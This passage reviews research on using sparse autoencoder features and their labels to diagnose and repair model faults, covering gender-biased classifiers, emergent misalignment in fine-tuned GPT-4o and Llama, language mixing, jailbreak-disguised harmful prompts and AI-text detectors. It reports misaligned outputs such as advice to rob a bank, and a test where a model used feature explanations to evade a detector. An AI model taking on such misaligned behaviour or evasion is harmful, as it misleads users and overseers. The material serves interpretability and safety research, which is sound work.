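To debug a model, a developer has to remove a fault as well as explain a response. This makes a wrong diagnosis easier to catch, because removing a feature that played no part in the fault won't fix it. In published cases, labels have often helped people understand what went wrong, but for most of the successful repairs, people chose features by measuring them. Simple repairs that used no features sometimes worked about as well.

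### From a fault to a repair

The developer first collects outputs with the fault and similar outputs without it, then ranks the features, either by how much more they fire when the fault occurs or by how much they seem to contribute to it. The developer reads the labels of the top features and decides which ones the model should not be using. The developer can then ablate those features every time the model runs, or retrain the model to rely on them less. Finally, the developer measures the fault again, along with the abilities that the repair might have damaged, since steering can change behaviour that a feature's label doesn't describe.

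In *Qwen-Scope*, a report on SAEs for the Qwen models, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a Qwen3 model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. They ranked the features by how strongly each fired on the answer, found a highly active one for Chinese and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. This is only one answer, and the label added little to the diagnosis because anyone could see the Chinese text. Labels should be more useful when the cause of a fault is unknown.

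### A classifier that relied on gender

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT for such cases. Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia 70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

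The usual remedy is to retrain on examples where gender and profession don't match. SHIFT assumes that no such examples are available. It first estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. If $m$ is the classifier's loss on a biography $x$, the effect of ablating feature $i$ is approximately

$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -f_i(x)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{f_i = \alpha f_i(x)}$$

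The sum averages the gradient at $N = 10$ points between zero and the feature's actual strength. Using a single gradient takes less compute but underestimates the effect of features in the earliest layers.

This produced a list of 67 features. Marks and colleagues inspected each one by hand, without automatic labels. They read the passages that activated it most and looked at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They then ablated the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

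| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
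| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the second column. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are measures of how closely a biography's activations match a set of concepts.

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Even without retraining, it matched the overall accuracy of removing the 55 features that Marks and colleagues found, using the balanced data, to contribute most to detecting gender. They take this as a sign that their judgements were highly informative. But both sets of 55 features came from the same list of 67, so they must share at least 43, and similar results were likely. Comparing SHIFT with removing 55 of the 67 at random would better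 test how much the human judgement contributed.

SHIFT depended on people being able to interpret the features. When Marks and colleagues tried it with neurons instead, they could interpret essentially none of them, so they had no basis for choosing which to remove and abandoned that version.

### Deleting the gendered words

A much simpler repair works almost as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, then training an ordinary classifier on layer 1 activations, gave an accuracy of 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was only 86.5%, so SHIFT with retraining was better on the same activations, although a developer can choose the layer that works best.

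Much of SHIFT's improvement also came from features tied to particular words. Ten of the 55 features belonged to the SAE placed directly after the model turns tokens into vectors, before it combines information between words. Ablating only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating only the other 45.

The post concludes that the task is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful. Someone has to know that gender is the problem before deleting gendered words, and SHIFT can reveal this, because a person who reads dozens of features about gendered language will soon notice. After that, editing the data takes less work than ablating features, and it tests the diagnosis directly, as CHIVE's edits to prompts do. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage if no list of words could capture the fault. As a better test, the post suggests a reward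 model that prefers flattering answers to correct ones.

### Personas behind bad advice

Sometimes developers can see a fault but not how it is connected to the training data. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

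To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of the model. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these ten features from fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

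The researchers interpreted the ten features only after choosing them. To do so, they read passages themselves and used labels by OpenAI's o3 and lists of the tokens each feature promotes. The strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona", fires on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several others concern sarcasm or satire, including one for deliberately bad advice.

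A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including some who give terrible advice. These labels suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice may make the model imitate those characters more, because doing so helps it predict the training answers, and that this also brings out the rest of their behaviour. References to a "bad boy persona" or something similar also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of models that OpenAI had rewarded for incorrect answers, which supports this explanation without relying on the labels.

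Choosing the features by their labels would have worked less well. One of the ten is described as "mixed-genre textual corpus", and another description is about fan fiction. Someone looking for the source of malicious advice would probably have skipped both. Many of the ten also track the character of a long stretch of text but fire on individual tokens with no obvious link to it, so labels based on the usual short passages would probably be poor.

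The toxic persona feature was also useful as a warning, because its activation increased when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation had fallen most. Several were related to helpful assistants, and steering experiments linked them to good behaviour. A developer who ranks features only by how much their activation increases would miss these.

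Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model without using features. The model had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and they retrained it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each. That is 140 examples, although they report 120. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. When they retrained the model on correct health advice instead, misaligned answers fell to 0.5%.

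The retraining didn't fully remove the fault. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. This fault was also relatively easy to diagnose, because they already knew what it was, could measure it automatically and had a version of the model from just before it appeared.

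### Ranking features by attribution

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows which features changed, but a feature can change greatly without causing the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore ranks features by their estimated contribution to the bad answer. The method needs only one model and a set of prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

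Let $a_t$ be the activation on token $t$ of the prompt and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the model's loss on a given answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation contained only an average amount of the feature's direction. The first factor, with its minus sign, is large if more of that direction would make the answer more likely. The second is large if the prompt contains more of the direction than usual. The gradient alone would also give high scores to features that could produce the answer but were absent from the prompt.

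Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the prompt and subtract the value for a good answer from the value for a bad one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical, and the difference on each token simplifies to

$$-\big((g_t^{\mathrm{bad}} - g_t^{\mathrm{good}}) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Attribution ranks a feature highly if it is active on the prompt and makes the bad answer more likely relative to the good one, even if its activation did not change during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might instead change how later layers use the feature, which attribution could detect but a comparison of activations would miss. Conversely, a feature for a new writing style might become much more active without affecting whether the advice is harmful.

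The method was tested on two models. One gave inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned (35 pairs of answers), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). Each test compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by activation difference. When steered, more of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the fault, and their average effect was larger than that of the features chosen by activation difference.

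Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated features in Gemma 2 9B to reduce stereotypes without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups. Choosing features by attribution worked better than choosing them by correlation for stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, but worse for bias related to education.

The same feature ranked first in both of OpenAI's cases. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. GPT-5 described the passages that most activated this feature as "long-form political argumentation", but it described text from a model steered with the feature as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". A developer with only the first description would probably have dismissed the feature as irrelevant to health advice. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called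 it the "provocative" feature, based on its effects.

Their formula uses a feature's decoder direction and ignores its encoder, so the feature can have a high attribution on a prompt where it does not fire. An input-side label, which describes the text that makes the feature fire, may then fail to describe what is in the prompt.

### Blocking features during training

Steering does not change a model's weights, so it suppresses a fault only while it is switched on. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes during training instead. Researchers interpret directions in the model's activations, use these interpretations to choose the directions that represent unwanted concepts, and remove them during fine-tuning, so that the model learns the task without relying on them. The Alignment Forum post describes the results of this and similar methods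 as promising, but the settings as "fairly toy".

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, choose the features without interpreting them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice, found the features whose activation had changed most, and kept 20 that passed two steering tests. Each one had to cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss:

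$$L_{\mathrm{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^{+}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\mathrm{orig}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^{-}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\mathrm{orig}} - z_k\big)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model during training and $z_k^{\mathrm{orig}}$ is its strength in the original model on the same text. $K^{+}$ contains features that rise with misalignment, and $K^{-}$ contains features that fall with it. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

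The model was meant to keep giving bad financial advice, as the training data required, without becoming malicious about anything else. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with little loss of coherence. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the blocked one improved the trade-off, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping coherence close to normal.

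Penalising the same 20 features also worked when Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the model on other kinds of bad data. Across six domains, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14%. Penalising random features, or those whose activation had changed most, had at most a partial effect, so the steering tests were important.

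Blocking features gave a better balance between preventing misalignment and preserving the trained task than four simpler methods. The first, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt, so that the model is less likely to adopt the behaviour in general. The second penalises changes in the model's outputs, and the other two steer the model during or after training. The comparison did not include brief retraining on correct examples, which had worked well for OpenAI and would be an obvious choice for a developer who does not need to preserve the bad advice.

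With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It disappeared when the activations at the blocked layer were replaced with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote each answer, so the harmful information was still passing through that layer along directions outside the chosen 20. A new search found more features there that could cause misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. A developer could label every blocked feature correctly and still miss other directions that carry the harmful information.

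### Language mixing and endless repetition

Deng and colleagues used a similar penalty to stop Qwen models from switching language unexpectedly. To select features for a language such as Chinese, they subtracted each feature's average activation on text in other languages from its average on Chinese text. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model when the Chinese features rose above their normal level on text in other languages. The selection didn't need feature labels because the language of each text was already known.

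In Qwen3 1.7B, the share of responses that switched to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%, and switches to Korean disappeared. In the 8B model, switches to Chinese fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%. Deng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and a different penalty, but their method had the lowest rate of switching in 11 of the 12 comparisons on these two models.

The repair had mixed effects on the models' other abilities, although the paper concludes that it preserved them. The 8B model's programming score rose by 2.4 points, but its scores fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 2.9 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. A developer might not accept those losses to fix a fault that affected fewer than one response in a hundred.

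Deng and colleagues changed their repair for endless repetition, where a model gets stuck repeating the same text, after looking closely at the features involved. They compared feature activations on the first and last occurrence of a repeated token. Suppressing the features with the largest increases reduced repetition, and turning them up caused it. But the same features also fired when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied the options in a multiple-choice test. A label such as "endless repetition" would have been too narrow, and penalising the features could have damaged useful behaviour.

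They therefore used the features to create bad examples for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they steered one of the model's sampled answers towards repetition, so that the model could learn to avoid repetition. In three Qwen models, this reduced repetition faster and much further than ordinary reinforcement learning. After this training, scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, while scores for following instructions fell by 0.7 to 2.1. A short script could also make repetitive examples by copying a sentence repeatedly, so these results don't show that the features were necessary.

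### Fixing the training data

Labels can also help a developer find or write better training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of the fine-tuning data for the open model Tulu 3, which showed that maths prompts in a special format had taught the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a way to predict what a set of preference data will teach a model and identify the examples responsible. Goodfire argues that developers can then correct any problems during the same training run.

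The clearest example of repairing a model with machine-written labels is Deng and colleagues' work to improve how Qwen3 8B handles harmful requests. They used a judge model to select safety-relevant features from their descriptions, and gave priority to features that did not fire on any of their existing safety examples. They then used other language models to write new prompts from the descriptions, along with suitable answers, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. This check protects against some bad labels, because a prompt based on a wrong description usually won't activate the feature.

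| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated from labels | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Examples generated from labels brought the model close to the accuracy it reached with 120,000 existing examples. The whole improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded. It is unclear how much the labels contributed, because the examples generated without features did not go through the activation check. Applying that check to ordinary safety prompts would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the check.

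### A self-driving planner

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) tested SAE features in a driving model rather than a language model. The model takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the best score.

One study of a driving model labelled groups of features instead of single ones, without using a language model to write the labels. It found four groups of features that tend to fire together and named each group after the most common driving instruction and the typical speed in the 50 scenes that activated it most. One group, for example, stood for driving straight ahead slowly or being stopped. The groups matched the driving instruction with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less impressive than it sounds because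 the instruction is one of the model's inputs.

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that respond to what the camera sees by turning green lights red in the images or adding stop signs and pedestrians. They then turned up the features that had responded most and measured the effect on braking. The direction of the effect matched the response to the edit in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.172. Turning up a feature that becomes more active at a red light is therefore only slightly more likely than not to make the car brake. The same gap between what activates a feature and what it does appears in language models.

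The repair addressed a common fault, in which the model proposes a good path but chooses a worse one. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small network to correct the model's path scores, using the SAE features' activations as input but not their labels. This reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's path by 3.44%.

The same network achieved 80% of this improvement with raw activations instead of SAE features. A version that learned its own encoder from scratch reduced the error by 2.86%. The average error before the repair was 1.40 metres, so the advantage of SAE features over raw activations was about one centimetre. The tests also compared paths with recorded drives, so the car's choices never affected what happened next, and a smaller error may not mean safer driving.

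## Using labels in classifiers and data analysis

Gagvani and colleagues built a network that rescores driving paths using SAE features as inputs, without using their labels. When the inputs have accurate labels, a person can use them to see why a classifier reached a decision. Researchers also use labelled features to study large collections of text, such as news headlines or political speeches. Most of this work involves running the language model on text without steering or retraining it.

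### How a readable classifier works

Suppose a developer has texts written by people and texts written by AI, and wants a classifier that tells them apart. An SAE produces a set of feature strengths for every token, but the classifier needs one set per document. Max pooling keeps each feature's highest strength anywhere in the document:

$$h_i = \max_t f_i(x_t)$$

A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight $\beta_i$ and estimates the probability that AI wrote the text:

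$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i \beta_i h_i\Big)$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total, called the logit, into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The explanation of a decision lists the features with the largest contributions, $\beta_i h_i$, and their labels.

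Each feature contributes exactly $\beta_i h_i$ to the logit, so setting it to zero changes the logit by that amount and has no other effect. A steered feature, by contrast, passes through later layers that may use it in unexpected ways. The reader of a classifier's explanation therefore only needs to know what in the text made the feature fire, so an input-side label is the right kind to use, although the explanation can still be wrong if the label is wrong.

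### A detector for AI-written text

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to detecting AI-generated text, where a wrong decision can harm someone, such as a student wrongly accused of cheating. It uses SAEs with 16,384 features each, at four layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a label of at most 20 words for each feature from ten documents. It then used the label to predict roughly how strongly the feature fired on 50 documents. The label's score, $s_i$, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. A filter removes every feature whose score is below a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.7:

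$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i \beta_i\, m_i h_i\Big)$$

They chose the penalty so that about 30 to 100 features would be active in a typical document.

They built three versions. The first used Google's published SAEs unchanged. The second used those SAEs after further training on texts from the detection task. For the third, they fine-tuned Gemma itself as a detector and then adapted the SAEs to it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of AI texts that a detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. COLING is a collection of text from 41 language models paired with human text, and RAID is a separate benchmark.

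| Detector | COLING, similar to training | COLING, new test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Over 930 features of grammar and style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Binoculars, off the shelf | 73.1 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| ReMoDetect, off the shelf | 65.1 | 86.7 | 67.8 |
| Published SAEs, all features | 91.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| Published SAEs, filtered | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
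| Adapted SAEs, all features | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Adapted SAEs, filtered | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma with SAEs, filtered | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The fine-tuned detector did best on familiar text but much worse on the new COLING set, where the adapted SAEs kept their accuracy. Filtering barely affected the adapted SAEs' performance. The paper says that filtering does not substantially reduce performance on new text, but with the published SAEs, the F1 score fell by eight points on the new COLING set, and the share of AI texts caught fell from 81.8% to 61.3% at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts. Even that 5% would produce many false accusations if few of the texts came from AI, for the same reason that a 90% detection score can mean little for a rare feature.

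The comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, a linear probe on the original Gemma's activations, so the good results on new text could be due to the activations and not to the SAE features. The off-the-shelf detectors were also at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on COLING, and the new test sets share some sources with the training data, including arXiv and Wikipedia.

The labels were more informative about what the detectors had learned. All the trained detectors were almost perfect at recognising AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers, so Dugan and colleagues suspected that they were relying on something superficial. One of the strongest features, labelled "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", fired in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. A feature for "seem" or "seems" fired in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI ones. A person can read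 such a list and decide which features the detector should be allowed to use. On general text, the published SAEs relied heavily on signs of where a text came from, such as HTML code and software licences, and these signs might not work for text from other sources.

### Testing the displayed reasons

To test whether the labels correctly explained the classifier's decisions, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 500 human and 500 AI documents from each dataset, trying to remove one feature at a time. Gemini saw the feature's label but not its activations. If the label is accurate, the rewrite should change the logit by about as much as setting the feature to zero does.

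On peer reviews, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.80 or 0.81 for the filtered detectors, and the direction agreed for 89–99% of features. On general text, the correlation was 0.41–0.62 and the direction agreed for 60–81%. The correlation was higher with the label filter than without it in all six comparisons.

Some of the disagreement comes from the test. One feature is labeled "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes", and punctuation is hard to remove by rewriting a text. Gemini's edits changed the feature's activation by about 1% of its usual strength, so the change in the logit must have come from other edits to the text.

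In a second test, Gemini tried to make AI-written documents pass as human-written. When it was only asked to make them sound more human, it changed the detector's verdict on at most 8.7% of them. It did much better when it also saw the ten features that contributed most in each direction, with their descriptions and the passages where they fired. The main text gives a success rate of 60–100% after three rounds of rewriting, but the appendix reports that on peer reviews, the verdict of the detector with adapted SAEs changed only 22% of the time, because its evidence was spread over about 150 features. A list of ten accurate labels can therefore leave out most of the reason for a decision. When the list does capture the reason, someone can also use it to evade the detector.

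Many labels were also too broad. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn labels into text-search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest also covered text that did not activate the feature. As with the "American cities" label, the scoring can miss this problem if the sample contains no such text.

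### Probes for known concepts

In 2025, two teams tested whether SAE features could also make classifiers more accurate when the researcher already knows which concept to detect. Both found that ordinary linear probes were usually better.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation on the last token. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baseline methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activations.

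They tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit would help. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured it on new examples, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average result on new examples. They then cut the training set to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. Neither change gave SAE probes an average advantage. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes also did no better when up to half the training labels were wrong, and they did worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts.

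When SAE probes pooled each feature by taking its maximum over the whole text, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% without pooling. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. This is why the missing linear probe matters for the AI-text detector. The same team's *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared against a stronger baseline.

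A label can sound accurate but mislead by omitting that the feature works only in some languages. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature does not fire on the French phrase.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task with more obvious practical value, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few features to generalise better, because it would have less capacity to learn accidental patterns.

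Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations generalized better, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one on the real activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

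The features were still useful for finding faults in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before the main comparison, and the fix also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI text, where AI texts tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. But they could also find this fault without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens and looking at where it responded most.

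Marks, who had helped develop SHIFT, objected that these experiments do not really test SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not make a probe with few inputs generalise better than an ordinary one, because the result depends on whether the concept is a simple combination of a few others. He thinks a fairer test is to let people read the features and remove the ones that should not matter, as SHIFT does. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this, having OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by the relevance of their labels. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on altered text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but all eight seemed necessary on a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from altering the text.

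### Searching for unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these failures concern tasks where someone names the concept in advance. AxBench's tasks are also of this type. SAEs should be more useful when the task is to find the concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" A linear probe can predict clicks, but it gives one direction, not a list of reasons. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate reasons, and a simple statistical test can pick out those that predict clicks.

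*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) turned this into a method called HypotheSAEs. The method trains an SAE on embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text, and selects the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate each selected feature with texts that do not, and describes the difference. This description serves as a hypothesis, for example that headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more engagement, or that restaurant reviews that mention food safety have lower ratings.

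On artificial datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs recovered those answers with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than the other methods. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods based on language models. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

An imperfect label does less damage here, because researchers can test the hypothesis it suggests without using the SAE. Once the label has suggested that surprise matters, a researcher can have people or a language model mark every headline that mentions surprise and check whether those headlines get more clicks. If the label is wrong, the hypothesis will probably fail, and the researcher will lose a possible discovery rather than publish a false one. The check also works if the label is right but the feature misses half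 the relevant headlines.

The check needs fresh data, because a search through thousands of features will find some that predict the outcome by chance. If none of 10,000 features were connected with clicks, about 500 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore proposes combining this kind of search with formal tests designed for many hypotheses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for background variables. For instance, a single comparison across two decades could miss a phrase that was more common among one party's speakers in the first decade and the other party's in the second.

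Researchers have also used this method to study what people reward in chatbot answers. According to Peng and colleagues, one study found that human judges in a preference dataset often favoured toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer could easily not think to test for either preference. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses features to compare models, and one of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for more context than GPT-5 does.

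Some studies of preferences present labels as explanations without testing them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether they rise or fall with human approval and has GPT-4o label them. *SparseRM* (2025) looks up the Neuronpedia labels of the ten features that matter most to a classifier of truthful answers. Four of the labels concern whether statements are correct, and the paper concludes that the model has developed internal mechanisms for judging this. But features that respond to words of denial could get the same labels. Rewriting the answers, as Dugan and colleagues did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

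The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain every result. The hidden behaviours in AuditBench were unknown to the auditors, yet feature labels hardly helped them. One likely reason is that HypotheSAEs has a recorded outcome for every text and can rank features by how well they predict it, whereas the auditors had only a list of active features. Marks points to another exception, in which the concept is known but nobody has data that isolates it, as with gender in the SHIFT experiment. Peng and Movva led the work on both HypotheSAEs and the argument for unknown concepts, so comparisons by other groups would strengthen the case.

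### Labels as filters

A search through thousands of features usually turns up some that are irrelevant to the researcher's question, and labels make it faster to discard them. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) study which aspects of a text affect its readers, for example what makes a comment at a city council meeting seem civil. They drop every feature whose Neuronpedia label contains a word such as "punctuation", "code" or "math". They also drop features that fire too often or never vary, which requires no labels.

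They then rank the remaining features by how consistently each helps to predict civility, read the labels and choose a few by hand. They steer a language model with each chosen feature to produce texts that contain more or less of it. Turning up a feature for insults changed a polite reply to a resident who wanted to ban leaf blowers into one that mocked the resident's "failed attempts at relevance".

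This filter relies on the label without testing it, while Dugan and colleagues' filter first checks whether the label predicts the feature's activity. The check matters because wrong labels are common. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". It would pass the keyword search, but someone choosing features for a study of Italy would skip it. The search would remove a feature for insults if its label were about code, and no one would know that it had been a candidate. The opposite error is easier to catch, because a punctuation feature with a label about politeness stays on the list, where someone can look at its passages.

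Excluding features by keywords in their labels can remove useful ones, even when the labels are accurate. Punctuation and formatting were among the best clues to AI-written peer reviews, so the same keywords would have removed some of that detector's strongest evidence. Exclamation marks might affect how civil a comment seems, and a simple search for "code" could discard a feature about building codes, which city councils often discuss. Refitting the classifier with the discarded features included would show whether the filter removed anything useful.

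If a feature with a wrong label survives the filters, the study may attribute its effect to the wrong concept. Feldman and colleagues measure how much of a feature a text contains by comparing the model's activations with the feature's decoder direction:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \cos(x_t, d_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of tokens. The formula does not use the label, so the measure can rise as intended even if the feature labelled "insults" actually makes the text more formal. The simulations could not reveal such an error either, because they generated the readers' reactions artificially. Before running the experiment on real people, a researcher could show someone the steered and unsteered texts without the label and ask how they differ.

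## The evidence each use requires

How much evidence a label needs depends on how it will be used. For an experiment that steers a model, showing someone steered and unsteered texts without the label is a good check. The same check would help little in an audit where the label only has to provide a lead, and it would be far too weak to show that a model has no hidden aims.

Two recent surveys grade evidence about features by the kind of claim it supports. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and set out weak, moderate and stronger evidence for claims about what a feature means, what it predicts, what part it plays in the model's computation and whether it helps to control the model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use six levels. At the lowest, an activation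 contains some information about a feature. At the highest, an explanation predicts the results of experiments that nobody used to build it. The uses of labels form a similar scale:

| Use of the label | Least sufficient test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest where to look | Blind trials with known answers, against investigators who have equal resources but no labels | Investigators with labels find no more than the others |
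| Identify a concept | New passages, including near misses and weak activations, and new texts written from the label | The feature fires on near misses or stays silent on texts that fit |
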